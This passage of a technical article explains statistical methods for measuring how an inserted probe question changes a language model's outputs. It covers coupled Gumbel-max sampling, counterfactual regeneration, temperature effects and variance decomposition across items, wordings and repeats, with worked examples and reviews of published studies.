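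In the approval example only the gap between the two scores matters, so the score of "decline" can be 0. The score of "approve" is then ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847 without the confidence question and ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.099 with it. Suppose the noise is 0.087 for "approve" and 1.031 for "decline", and the temperature is 1:

| | Unprobed run | Probed run |
|---|---|---|
| Total for "approve" | 0.847 + 0.087 = 0.934 | 1.099 + 0.087 = 1.186 |
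| Total for "decline" | 0 + 1.031 = 1.031 | 0 + 1.031 = 1.031 |
| Answer | Declines | Approves |

The noise favours "decline" by 0.944, which is enough to outweigh a score of 0.847 but not one of 1.099. The two answers differ only when the noise falls between these two values, and that happens in 5% of draws. The question can never turn an approval into a refusal here, because any noise weak enough to let the unprobed model approve also lets the probed model approve:

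| Unprobed run | Probed run | Independent runs | Coupled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| Approves | Declines | 0.175 | 0 |
| Declines | Approves | 0.225 | 0.05 |
| Declines | Declines | 0.075 | 0.25 |

In both columns the unprobed model approves 70% of the time and the probed model 75%. Coupling changes only which answers appear together.

If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the probed result minus the unprobed one averages 0.05 in both columns. When the runs are independent, the variance of one difference is the sum of the two runs' variances, 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3975. When they are coupled, the difference is 1 in 5% of pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, about an eighth as large. A study with coupled runs therefore needs fewer pairs to detect the same shift.

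Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the general relation:

variance when independent = variance when coupled + 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together under shared noise. In the example it is 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.175, and the variance falls by twice that, 0.35. The paper proves that the covariance is always positive with two single-token options. With a larger vocabulary, it proves the same for questions with one correct token, if the two next-token distributions are similar enough.

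Coupling is useful when the model writes something before it decides, or when the researcher scores a longer text. A single-token decision doesn't need it because the researcher can read the two probabilities directly, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues concede about their own two-option case.

### Measured savings

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested coupling on models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In one experiment, Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters answered each multiple-choice question on college computer science ten times at temperature 0.7. Coupled runs needed 40% fewer samples than independent runs to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 0.034. The reduction reached 75% for pairs of more similar models, but was essentially zero for very different models because their scores did not rise and fall together.

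In tests of eight Qwen models, coupling saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of the pairs on computer science questions, 61% on school mathematics and 32% on programming problems. It made little difference for most pairs on two of the three tests, but it adds almost no computation.

These experiments compare different models on the same prompt, not one model with and without a probe. The theory depends only on how similar the next-token distributions are, so it should apply to probes too. A short inserted question may well change those distributions less than replacing the model does, so the savings could be larger. But a question can also change the topic or format of what follows, and the experiments did not directly measure that case.

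Each Gumbel number belongs to a particular token, so two models with different vocabularies can't share the numbers without extra work. Probed and unprobed runs of one model avoid this problem because they have the same vocabulary. The researcher still needs access to the next-token probabilities, which an interface that returns only text doesn't provide.

### Why the gain shrinks as the texts diverge

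Shared noise keeps two runs choosing the same tokens only while their scores are similar. Once the runs choose different tokens, they still use the same Gumbel numbers at the next position, but they apply them to unrelated sets of scores. If one text is a word longer, the numbers used to choose a verb in one run may be used to choose a comma in the other.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this reduces the gain. Suppose the model reasons before it decides, and let c be the probability that the two texts are still identical when it reaches the decision. Assume the decisions are fully coupled if the texts are identical and independent otherwise, with approval probabilities of 0.70 and 0.75 in both cases. The variance of the paired difference is then 0.3975 − 0.35c. With the 99% agreement per token assumed earlier, c is 0.37 after 100 tokens and the variance is 0.27, a reduction of about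 a third instead of 88%. After 500 tokens, c is below 0.01 and the variance is about 0.395.

Results can be better than this with real texts, since two differently worded paragraphs may lead to the same decision for the same reasons. A researcher can also reserve one set of Gumbel numbers for the decision token and use it in both runs, wherever that token appears. This is valid because the reserved numbers are independent of everything the model wrote before. Sharing them helps most when the reasoning leaves the decision open, and helps little when the reasoning has already made one option nearly certain, because the last draw then hardly matters.

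### Side effects of interventions

Coupling can also show how an intervention changes individual texts. Ravfogel and colleagues take a sentence that a model has already written and ask what an altered version of the model would have written with the same noise. The original noise is usually unknown, so at each position they randomly draw Gumbel noise that would have made the original model choose the observed token. They draw the observed token's total, which is its score plus its noise, then draw the other tokens' totals from the range below it, and subtract the scores to get the noise. They add this noise to the altered model's scores and generate again.

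In the approval example, the method would start from an unprobed refusal, which means the noise favoured "decline" by more than 0.847. In one in six such refusals (0.05/0.30), the noise favoured it by less than 1.099, so the model would have approved after the confidence question.

The method is useful for studying side effects because the model writes exactly the same sentence again if the intervention does nothing. Two independently sampled texts would differ a great deal even if the intervention had no effect.

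Ravfogel and colleagues prompted GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b with the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences and let them continue for up to 25 tokens, producing 500 sentences for each intervention. They then regenerated each sentence with an altered model. One intervention, MEMIT, edits a single fact in the model's weights. They used it to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome and the koala's habitat from Australia to New Zealand. Other interventions steered activations towards truthfulness or along a direction related to gender. Hardly any of the sentences were about these subjects, so a precise intervention should have left them unchanged.

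None of the methods left the text unchanged. MEMIT changed it least, with an edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) of 10–15% of the sentence length, and steering changed it more. In sentences about the Louvre, the edit also altered unrelated details. In one sentence, Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308; after the edit, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

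This is good evidence that the interventions affected text they were not meant to affect. Edit distance is a less reliable measure of how strong the effect was, because changing one close choice between tokens early in a sentence can produce as large a distance as slightly shifting the probabilities at every token. The average change in next-token probabilities over the original sentence would distinguish the two cases. The models are also small and old by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

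### The coupling is a choice

The Gumbel-max method is one way to pair the runs, and other methods pair them differently. A language model supplies probabilities, and the decoder uses a rule to turn noise into tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two such rules can produce the same output distributions, with and without an intervention, but give different results for what a particular sentence would have become. Sampling can't show which rule is right, because the distributions are the same under both.

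This limits what a researcher can claim about single outputs. The question raises the approval rate by five points under every pairing, because the difference in means depends only on each run's own distribution, which pairing doesn't change. But the share of runs in which the question changes the answer depends on the pairing. It is 5% under Gumbel-max and 40% with independent runs, and other pairings could give anything from 5% to 55%.

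Coupling can even reverse rankings based on pairwise comparisons. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts. The first model gives the preferred answer with probability 0.40 on one prompt and 1.00 on the other, the second with 0.48 and 0.90, and the third with 0.50 and 0.89. A model wins a comparison when it gives the preferred answer and its opponent doesn't. The third model has the highest average win rate under independent sampling, but the first has the highest under coupling. Coupling also changed the ranking in their data. When GPT-4o judged answers to 500 user questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place under independent sampling, but the original ranked above the copy under coupling.

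Gumbel-max has advantages over the alternatives. Laying probabilities end to end makes the pairing depend on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary, as the draw of 0.80 showed. Gumbel-max rules out that kind of switch through a property called counterfactual stability. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates the property with two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the decoder picks A and a change then raises A's probability to 0.7, the same noise must pick A again. Of the works discussed here, this paper comes closest to the case of an inserted question, because it studies small changes to the prompt, such as a new name for a character in a story. Ravfogel and colleagues report that its Gumbel-max texts stayed closer to the originals than texts from the end-to-end method.

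Ravfogel and colleagues add a theorem about decoders that give each token a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution, then pick the token with the highest total. With more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise makes such a decoder reproduce the model's probabilities. But they acknowledge that decoders need not work this way, and that other rules are also counterfactually stable.

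Stability also has a drawback. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this kind of coupling always makes the observed token more probable in the paired run. In the approval example, a probed run declines 25% of the time overall, but 83% of the time (0.25/0.30) when its unprobed partner declined. Coupling is meant to do this, and it works well as long as a token means the same thing in both runs.

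Sharing randomness between the two runs makes the comparison noisier when the probe changes what the answers mean. Suppose the model answers "A" or "B", and the probe happens to swap the letters, so that "A" means approve in the unprobed run and decline in the probed one. Noise that favours "A" then makes approval more likely in one run and declining more likely in the other. The variance of the paired difference rises to 0.5475, higher than with independent runs. The average difference is still 0.05, so the swap doesn't bias the result, but the researcher needs more samples for the same precision. The researcher can avoid this by attaching the noise to the decision instead of the letter.

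### Temperature as a setting

Unlike a seed, a temperature is a meaningful quantity that sets how strongly the decoder favours high-scoring tokens. In the Gumbel formula, multiplying every total by T doesn't change which is largest, so the decoder picks the same token as it would by comparing z_i + T × G_i. The temperature therefore sets how much noise the decoder adds to the scores.

With two options, the temperature formula becomes

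P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

where g is the score of "approve" minus the score of "decline". As before, g is 0.847 without the confidence question and 1.099 with it. These gaps don't depend on the temperature, assuming that the reply to the question stays the same, but the approval probabilities do:

| Temperature | Unprobed | Probed | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 3.0 |
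| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.900 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shift grows as the temperature falls from 2, peaks at about 5.8 points near 0.6 and then shrinks to zero. At high temperatures, the noise outweighs the difference between the scores and pulls both probabilities towards one half. At low temperatures, the model nearly always approves with or without the question, so the two probabilities barely differ. The question has the same effect on the scores in every row, yet two studies using different temperatures could correctly report shifts of 5.5 points and zero.

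A report of a probe's effect should therefore state the temperature at which it was measured. To learn how a probe affects a deployed system, the obvious choice is the temperature that system uses. Restrictions on sampling, such as a limit on the number of candidate tokens, should stay the same as the temperature changes, because they also alter the distribution.

### What a temperature sweep can reveal

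Running the comparison at several temperatures can reveal an effect that a single temperature would hide. In the example, greedy decoding hides the shift, but sampling at a temperature of 0.5 or 1 reveals it.

A temperature sweep can also indicate how the probe acts. When the decision is a single token, the log-odds of approval equal g/T, so the shift in log-odds multiplied by the temperature is the same at every temperature (0.251 in the example). If the measured product varies with temperature by more than sampling noise allows, the probe is not simply adding a fixed amount to the score of "approve". The text before the decision may be carrying part of the effect.

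The unprobed model's approval rate is informative for the same reason. Measuring it at several temperatures can distinguish two models that approve equally often at temperature 1. If the decision is one token with probability 0.70 at temperature 1, the approval rate rises to 0.99 at temperature 0.2. In the earlier example, where the model first chooses whether to discuss risks or benefits, the rate is also about 0.70 at temperature 1 but falls to 0.56 at temperature 0.2, because the model discusses the risks more often and approves less often when it does.

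With more than two options, even the direction of an effect can depend on the temperature. Take the customer-support scores again and suppose that a probe adds 1.0 to the score of "look up order" and 0.9 to the score of "escalate case":

| Temperature | "Escalate case", unprobed | "Escalate case", probed | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.075 | −1.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.202 | 0.208 | +0.6 |
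| 2.0 | 0.255 | 0.278 | +2.3 |

At low temperatures, the share of "escalate case" falls because it competes mainly with "look up order", which gained more. At high temperatures, its share rises because it also takes probability from the two options that gained nothing.

Researchers can couple a temperature sweep by using the same Gumbel numbers at every temperature. In the draw worked out above, where the noise favoured "decline" by 0.944, the unprobed model approves at temperatures below 0.90 (0.847/0.944) and the probed model at temperatures below 1.16 (1.099/0.944). Averaging many draws this way gives smoother curves than using fresh noise at each temperature. The results at different temperatures are then no longer independent, and the analysis must account for this.

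If a service ignores the requested temperature, a sweep would produce the same distribution at every setting, so it is worth checking the documentation before treating a flat result as a finding about the model.

### Why pooling temperatures hides the result

Pooling the outputs from all temperatures loses this information. With equal numbers of runs at 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, the average shift in the approval example is 3.6 points, which is not the shift at any of the four temperatures. In the customer-support example, the average is only 0.6 points because a fall at one temperature partly cancels a larger rise at another.

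Unequal numbers of probed and unprobed runs at each temperature cause a larger error. In the extreme case, all the unprobed runs use temperature 0.5 and all the probed runs use temperature 1. The researcher then compares an unprobed approval rate of 0.845 with a probed rate of 0.750 and concludes that the confidence question lowers approval by 9.5 points, when it raises approval by about five points at either temperature. Running the same number of probed and unprobed outputs at each temperature prevents this.

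Pooling outputs across temperatures can also make a study look larger than it is. Ten seeds at each of five temperatures produce fifty outputs, but only ten come from any one distribution. An average over temperatures is meaningful if users run the model at a known mix of temperatures, and each temperature should then be weighted by its share of that mix.

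## How is output variation divided among sampling, wording, items and the probe?

Even at a single temperature, outputs vary with token sampling, wording and the choice of items. A researcher who measures these sources separately can work out how precisely a study estimates a probe's effect, and whether adding repeats, wordings or items would improve that precision most.

### The law of total variance

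The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance between each score and the mean. If the scores fall into groups, such as one group per request, the law of total variance splits this total exactly in two:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here Y is the score, X is the group and E stands for an average. Var(E[Y | X]) measures how much the group averages differ. E[Var(Y | X)] measures how much scores differ within a group, averaged over the groups.

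Applying the law again inside each group separates wordings from repeats. Suppose the researcher puts two requests into two differently worded instructions. The approval probabilities below still average 0.70 without the confidence question and 0.75 with it:

| Request | Wording | Unprobed | Probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 | B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | A | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | B | 0.40 | 0.48 |

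An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Without the question, the model approves Request 1 with an average probability of 0.90 and Request 2 with 0.50. Both lie 0.20 from the overall mean of 0.70, so items contribute a variance of 0.20² = 0.04. Rewording moves the probability by 0.05 either side of the average for Request 1 and by 0.10 for Request 2, which contributes (0.05² + 0.10²)/2 = 0.00625. A run that approves with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so repeats contribute the average of p(1 − p) across requests and wordings, which is 0.16375. The three parts add up to 0.21, which is 0.70 × 0.30. Repeats account for 78% of the variance among single outputs, items for 19% and wordings for 3%.

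The probe accounts for very little of the total variance. If half of all runs include the confidence question, the mean approval rates in the two conditions are 0.70 and 0.75. Each is 0.025 from the overall mean, so the variance between conditions is 0.000625, or 0.3% of the total, even though the question shifts the approval rate by five percentage points. A share of variance is therefore a poor way to report a probe effect. The variance components are more useful for calculating how far the estimated shift could be off by chance.

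### A model for the probe effect

A mixed model expresses each score as an overall average plus separate contributions from each source. For item i, wording w and repeat r, it can take this form:

Y = μ + a_i + b_w + ab_iw + c × (β + u_i + v_w + z_iw) + e

The number c is 1 if the run includes the probe and 0 if it doesn't, so the terms in brackets apply only to probed runs. The other symbols have these meanings:

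- μ is the average unprobed score.
- a_i, b_w and ab_iw are the amounts by which an item, a wording and a particular combination of the two raise or lower that score.
- β is the average probe effect.
- u_i, v_w and z_iw are the amounts by which the probe effect on an item, under a wording and for a particular combination differs from β.
- e is the sampling noise in a single run.

The terms u_i, v_w and z_iw are interactions, which describe how the effect of one factor depends on another. In the table, the question raises the approval probability under wordings A and B by 2 and 0 points for Request 1, and by 10 and 8 points for Request 2. The average effect β is 5 points. The average is 1 point for Request 1 and 9 points for Request 2, so u_i is −4 and +4. The average is 6 points under wording A and 4 points under wording B, so v_w is +1 and −1. These numbers reproduce all four effects exactly,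 so z_iw is zero.

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so a model that adds up contributions is only an approximation for yes-or-no outcomes. To check whether this mattered, Messing re-estimated one set of variance components on the log-odds scale. Items remained the largest source, with 71.4% of the variance, but the share due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

### Random and fixed factors

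Items and wordings are random factors in the model, and the probe is a fixed one. A factor is random if its levels are a sample from a larger population that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a meta-analysis of experiments on human reasoning, argues that psychologists should treat the syllogisms they test as a sample, because they rarely care only about those particular syllogisms. Similarly, a researcher who tests the confidence question on 50 requests usually wants to know how it affects requests in general. The probe is fixed because its two levels, present and absent, are the only ones of interest. Messing also treats temperature as fixed and compares it to a dose.

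Researchers commit what psychologists call the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy when they test a few stimuli and generalise as if the choice of stimuli added no uncertainty. A common remedy is to run two analyses, one that averages over stimuli and tests across participants, and another that averages over participants and tests across stimuli. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that this improves on a single analysis but doesn't keep the false positive rate at the intended level. A statistical model that includes participants and stimuli together as random factors is better, and the same reasoning applies to items and wordings.

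This mistake is common in published tests of language models. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, reports confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Messing reanalysed its results for 17 models. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, but intervals that also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software connecting the model to the computer separated none.

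More data can make the problem worse. Messing took matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better, and had other models judge them. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Adding matches narrows the interval around the result for that one judge and wording, which may differ from the average.

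Researchers disagree about which prompts belong to the same population. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three kinds of prompt (a basic one, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates adding retrieved documents) as a sample of commonly used strategies. Messing argues that asking for step-by-step reasoning can change what a test measures and is better studied as a separate factor. Messing's approach is safer for a probe, because averaging over both conditions would hide any difference in the confidence question's effect when the model reasons first. Three prompts are also very few for estimating a variance, as the earlier calculation for three seeds showed.

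### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every item appears with every wording. The table above is crossed because both requests appear inside both instructions. In a nested design, each item has its own wordings, as when a researcher writes separate paraphrases of each request.

Only a crossed design can separate a wording's average effect from its effect on particular items. In the table, wordings contribute 0.00625 to the variance of the unprobed scores. Of this, 0.005625 comes from the difference in average approval probability between wording A (0.775) and wording B (0.625). The other 0.000625 arises because the wording matters slightly more for Request 2 than for Request 1. If each request had its own two paraphrases, no wording would have an average across requests, and the researcher could estimate only the sum of these two components.

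A nested design can still be more precise because it uses many more wordings. Crossing five instructions with 50 requests gives five wordings in total, while writing five paraphrases of each request gives 250. In the nested design, an unusual wording affects the result for one request instead of all 50.

### What cancels when both conditions match

If the researcher runs the same items in the same wordings with and without the probe, the differences among items and wordings drop out of the comparison. For each combination, the researcher averages the probed scores and subtracts the average of the unprobed scores. The terms μ, a_i, b_w and ab_iw appear in both averages and cancel, which leaves

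difference = β + u_i + v_w + z_iw + leftover sampling noise

It therefore doesn't matter that the model approves Request 2 much less often than Request 1. But because the question has a larger effect on Request 2, a study that happened to include more requests of that kind would find a larger average shift. Matching the conditions can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items, which shrinks only as the researcher adds more of them.

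The effect of the probe's wording never cancels, because unprobed runs contain no counterpart to it. "How confident are you, from 0 to 9?" and "Rate your certainty on a scale of 0 to 9" may shift the approval rate by different amounts. A researcher who uses only one measures the effect of that sentence, and more items or repeats can't show whether another version would have the same effect. A study should therefore vary the wording of both the question and the instruction, for example by pairing each version of the instruction with a different version of the question. The variance of v_w then covers both. For an activation intervention, the researcher could instead compute the direction separately from several sets of examples.

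### The standard error of the mean probe effect

The estimated probe effect is the average of the differences over all combinations. With I items, W wordings and R repeats per combination in each condition, its squared standard error is

SE² = s_i²/I + s_w²/W + s_iw²/(IW) + 2s_r²/(IWR)

The first three variances, s_i², s_w² and s_iw², are those of u_i, v_w and z_iw. They measure how much the probe effect varies across items, across wordings, and across combinations of the two beyond what items and wordings explain separately. The last, s_r², is the variance among repeats. Its term has a factor of 2 because each difference is between a probed and an unprobed average, each with its own noise. The formula assumes a crossed design and independent runs. Coupled sampling would reduce only the last term.

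Suppose that s_i = 0.10, s_w = 0.05, s_iw = 0 and s_r² = 0.20. This s_i means that the question's effect varies considerably between requests. If the effects are normally distributed around 5 points, the question lowers the approval probability for about 31% of requests. s_r² is close to the average of 0.70 × 0.30 and 0.75 × 0.25.

With 50 items, 5 wordings and 10 repeats, the formula gives

SE² = 0.01/50 + 0.0025/5 + 0.40/2,500 = 0.0002 + 0.0005 + 0.00016 = 0.00086

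The standard error is the square root of the total squared error, 0.029 or 2.9 percentage points. More than half of the squared error comes from the five wordings. With 25 wordings and 2 repeats, the wording term falls to 0.0001 and the standard error to 2.1 points. Both designs take 5,000 runs, half of them probed. An approximate 95% interval around a shift of five points would run from −0.7 to 10.7 points with five wordings and from 0.8 to 9.2 with 25.

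Other ways of spending the same 5,000 runs give these results:

| Items | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 250 | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 25 | 1 | 1.9 |

The repeats term is 0.00016 in every row because it depends only on the total number of runs. For a fixed number of runs, new items and wordings are therefore always at least as good for precision as more repeats. With 50 items and 5 wordings, even unlimited repeats would lower the standard error only to 2.6 points.

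A researcher who used only one wording couldn't estimate s_w, so they would leave out that term and report a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 5.3. If they also ignored differences among items, leaving only sampling noise, they would report 1.3.

Using different items in the probed and unprobed runs also increases the standard error. Suppose the approval probability has a standard deviation of 0.20 across requests, as in the small table. If the probed and unprobed runs each used a different set of 50 requests, the squared standard error would grow by 2 × 0.04/50 = 0.0016. With 25 wordings and 2 repeats, the standard error would rise from 2.1 to 4.5 points.

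Writing many good versions of a question takes effort, but the researcher need not use all of them with every request. If the researcher wrote five new versions for each of the 50 requests, the wording term would be 0.0025/250 and the standard error would be 1.9 points with ten repeats. Drawing each request's versions from a large shared pool would also lower the standard error, but by less.

### Estimating the components

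The researcher has to estimate these variances from data, and sampling noise inflates the obvious estimates. Suppose the researcher averages the probe effect over 50 items for each of five wordings. The variance of the five averages estimates more than s_w², because every average still contains some noise:

expected variance of the wording averages = s_w² + s_iw²/I + 2s_r²/(IR)

In the example, the apparent variance among wordings is 0.0025 + 0.0008 = 0.0033 with ten repeats. With one repeat it is 0.0025 + 0.008 = 0.0105, about three quarters of which is sampling noise. The researcher can correct for this by estimating s_r² from repeats of the same combination and subtracting its contribution. This requires at least two repeats per combination, because with only one the researcher can't distinguish noise from an effect specific to that combination.

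Statistical software usually estimates all the components together by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that make the data most probable after allowing for the estimated averages. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a study in which seven models scored the same texts, notes that subtraction and REML give the same estimates in its balanced design. In general, the two methods agree when every combination has the same number of runs and no estimate is negative. REML is more convenient when some runs fail or the design is otherwise unbalanced.

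Messing recommends running a small pilot study that crosses all the factors likely to matter, then using its variance components to plan the main study. The formula above can be used to do this for a probe. A pilot with three or four wordings gives only a rough estimate of s_w, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a larger s_w before choosing a design.

### Published decompositions

No study discussed in this section divides the variance of a probe effect in this way. Several divide the variance of ordinary outputs or scores, and show how much wordings and repeats can matter.

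In their plastic-bottle experiment, which crossed models with prompts, Haase and colleagues also had an automated system rate the originality of each answer's ideas from 1 to 5. Models accounted for 40.9% of the variance in originality, prompts for 36.4%, the interaction between model and prompt for 12.1%, and repeats for 10.6%.

Small changes of wording had little effect, even though the prompts accounted for a large share of the variation. Four of the ten prompts made minor changes to the basic prompt, such as rephrasing it or adding spelling mistakes, and scored about the same as the original. Five others used different strategies, such as telling the model to avoid generic ideas or that it is the most creative person on the planet. The effects of these strategies varied between models. On the "most creative person" prompt, Gemma 3 27B scored 2.11 standard deviations above its own average,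 while Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.48 above its own. A probe whose effect differs this much between models would need a separate estimate for each.

Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompts' share, but they calculated it by resampling outputs within the same models and prompts, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only ten prompts. With ten values from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so another ten prompts could easily have produced a quite different share.

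In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice tests. They changed each question in fifteen ways that should leave the correct answer the same, for example by paraphrasing it or by adding typing errors, extra spaces, emotional phrases or quotation marks around the prompt. They then used the law of total variance to split the variance in each model's correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones.

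These figures are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once and could not separate sampling noise from the effect of the change. If a model approved a request with probability 0.70 in every wording, the results of single runs would still have a variance of 0.21 across wordings. They ran Claude at temperature zero and assume that noise is small when decoding is nearly deterministic. That assumption is reasonable for models that do run that way, but they acknowledge that noise may be larger for models they reached through a company's interface.

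Their analysis also treats the changes as nested within questions, although most kinds of change apply to every question. It therefore combines a general loss of accuracy, such as typing errors might cause, with changed answers to particular questions. Separating the two helps in planning a study, because error from a wording's general effect shrinks only as wordings are added, while error from its effects on particular items also shrinks as items are added.

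In one analysis, Messing divided the variance of a mean benchmark score by source, using AILuminate, a test of whether models' answers are safe. The analysis covered 141 answers, three models as judges, five wordings of the judges' instructions and eight repeats. Differences among judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences among answers within a category for 20.8%, disagreement between judges about particular answers for 16.7%, and the interaction between wording and judge for 12.4%. Wording on its own and repeats each accounted for less than 0.5%.

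A second analysis used 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. Questions accounted for 79.9% of the variation, the interaction between question and model for 10.5%, models for 6.7% and all terms involving wording for 2.7%. Everything else, including repeats, accounted for about 0.2%.

Messing also calculated the error of different designs. On AILuminate, three judges and three wordings without repeats would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, but would need nine times as many runs. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and need 120 times as many runs as the one-judge, one-wording design. On MMLU, using the available runs to repeat each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that added questions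 first and then wordings. Repeats were also the least useful way to use extra runs in the calculation for the confidence question.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten questions from a survey of human values, about subjects such as trust, national pride and abortion. They measured sampling noise with ten seeds at one wording, and sensitivity to wording with 30 versions of the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message). The versions combined three tones, which were neutral, friendly and combative, with ten descriptions of the person whom the model should imagine being. For each model and question, they then calculated

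ratio = (standard deviation across seeds + standard deviation across wordings) / standard deviation across models

The median ratio was 0.87, and the ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question. In those pairs, by this measure, a model's answer varied more with noise and wording than answers differed between models.

Adding standard deviations overstates the combined variation of independent sources, because variances add and standard deviations don't. Two independent sources with standard deviations of 1 have a combined standard deviation of 1.41, not 2. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper bound, but some ratios between 1 and 1.41 would fall below 1 under the usual formula. The study probably understates sampling noise for the commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at deterministic settings, so its standard deviation across seeds was zero on every question.

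Noise can depend on the wording, so measuring it at a single wording can be misleading. For Request 1 in the table, the variance among repeats is 0.0475 under wording A and 0.1275 under wording B, so a researcher who measured it only under wording A would underestimate the average. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, where they vary the wording, the model's training and the decoding one at a time. They note that an ambiguous prompt can also make sampled answers more varied, so their separate scores don't add up to a total. The law of total variance avoids this problem by averaging the noise over all wordings, but this requires repeats at every wording.

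### Why the shares are not comparable

Published estimates of the prompt's share of output variance differ widely, even for the same test. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributes 2.7% to wording.

| Study | What the shares divide | Due to wording or prompt | Due to repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | Variance of single outputs | 36.4% | 10.6% |
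| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | Variance of single outputs | 4.2% | 33.7% |
| Romanou and colleagues, eight models | Variance of single graded answers | Over a quarter to about half | Not separated from wording |
| Messing, AILuminate | Variance of the mean score | Under 0.5%, plus 12.4% jointly with judges | Under 0.5% |
| Messing, MMLU | Variance of the mean score | 2.7% | 0.2% at most |

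One reason is that some shares describe single outputs and others describe a mean. Averaging shrinks each component by a different amount, so the shares change even though the model behaves in exactly the same way. The example with s_i = 0.10, s_w = 0.05 and s_r² = 0.20 shows how far apart the results can be:

| Quantity | Items | Wordings | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between one probed and one unprobed run | 2% | 1% | 97% |
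| Mean effect with 50 items, 5 wordings, 10 repeats | 23% | 58% | 19% |
| Mean effect with 50 items, 25 wordings, 2 repeats | 43% | 22% | 35% |

Both rows are correct, although the first could suggest that wording hardly matters and the second that it matters more than anything else. Messing notes a similar contrast in AILuminate, where individual answers vary a good deal between repeats, but this variation contributes almost nothing to the variance of the mean.

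A factor's share of the variance also depends on which other factors a study includes, because the shares must add up to 100%. Haase and colleagues compare twelve models, and differences among the models account for much of the variance. For a single model, those differences disappear, and the interaction between model and prompt becomes part of that model's response to prompts. On average, prompts would then account for about 82% of the variance in originality and 31% of the variance in the number of ideas. Their study has no component for items because it used only one object, a plastic bottle.

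The choice of wordings matters just as much. Messing used four wordings that all asked for the answer in the same format, and accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, but Romanou and colleagues included much harsher changes. Across their six tests, putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 percentage points, while none of the paraphrases lowered it. A study that used only those paraphrases would have found a much smaller effect of wording in that model.

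For these reasons, a researcher can't use a published share to plan a probe study. Variances in the original units are easier to reuse if the task and model are similar. But they describe how much scores vary, whereas the standard error of a probe effect depends on how much the effect varies. A model's scores may change a lot with wording even if the probe effect is the same in every wording.

### When paraphrases are not interchangeable

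The formula treats wordings as exchangeable, meaning that the researcher has no reason to expect any particular wording to give a higher or lower result than the others. Each wording can therefore count as a random draw from one population, though their results may differ. Messing requires all wordings to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method.

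A single wording that breaks this rule can dominate the estimates. Messing tried a fifth MMLU wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the answers before they reached a choice. If Messing had kept this wording and counted those answers as wrong, the share of variation due to wording would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

The same thing can happen to a probe effect. Suppose four versions of the confidence question each raise the approval rate by 5 points, but a fifth, "Are you sure you should approve this?", lowers it by 15. The fifth is a different question, since it suggests that the model should decline. Including it reduces the average effect from 5 points to 1 and raises the estimate of s_w from 0 to 8.9 points. The probe would then look weak and unstable, even though the other four versions all had the same effect.

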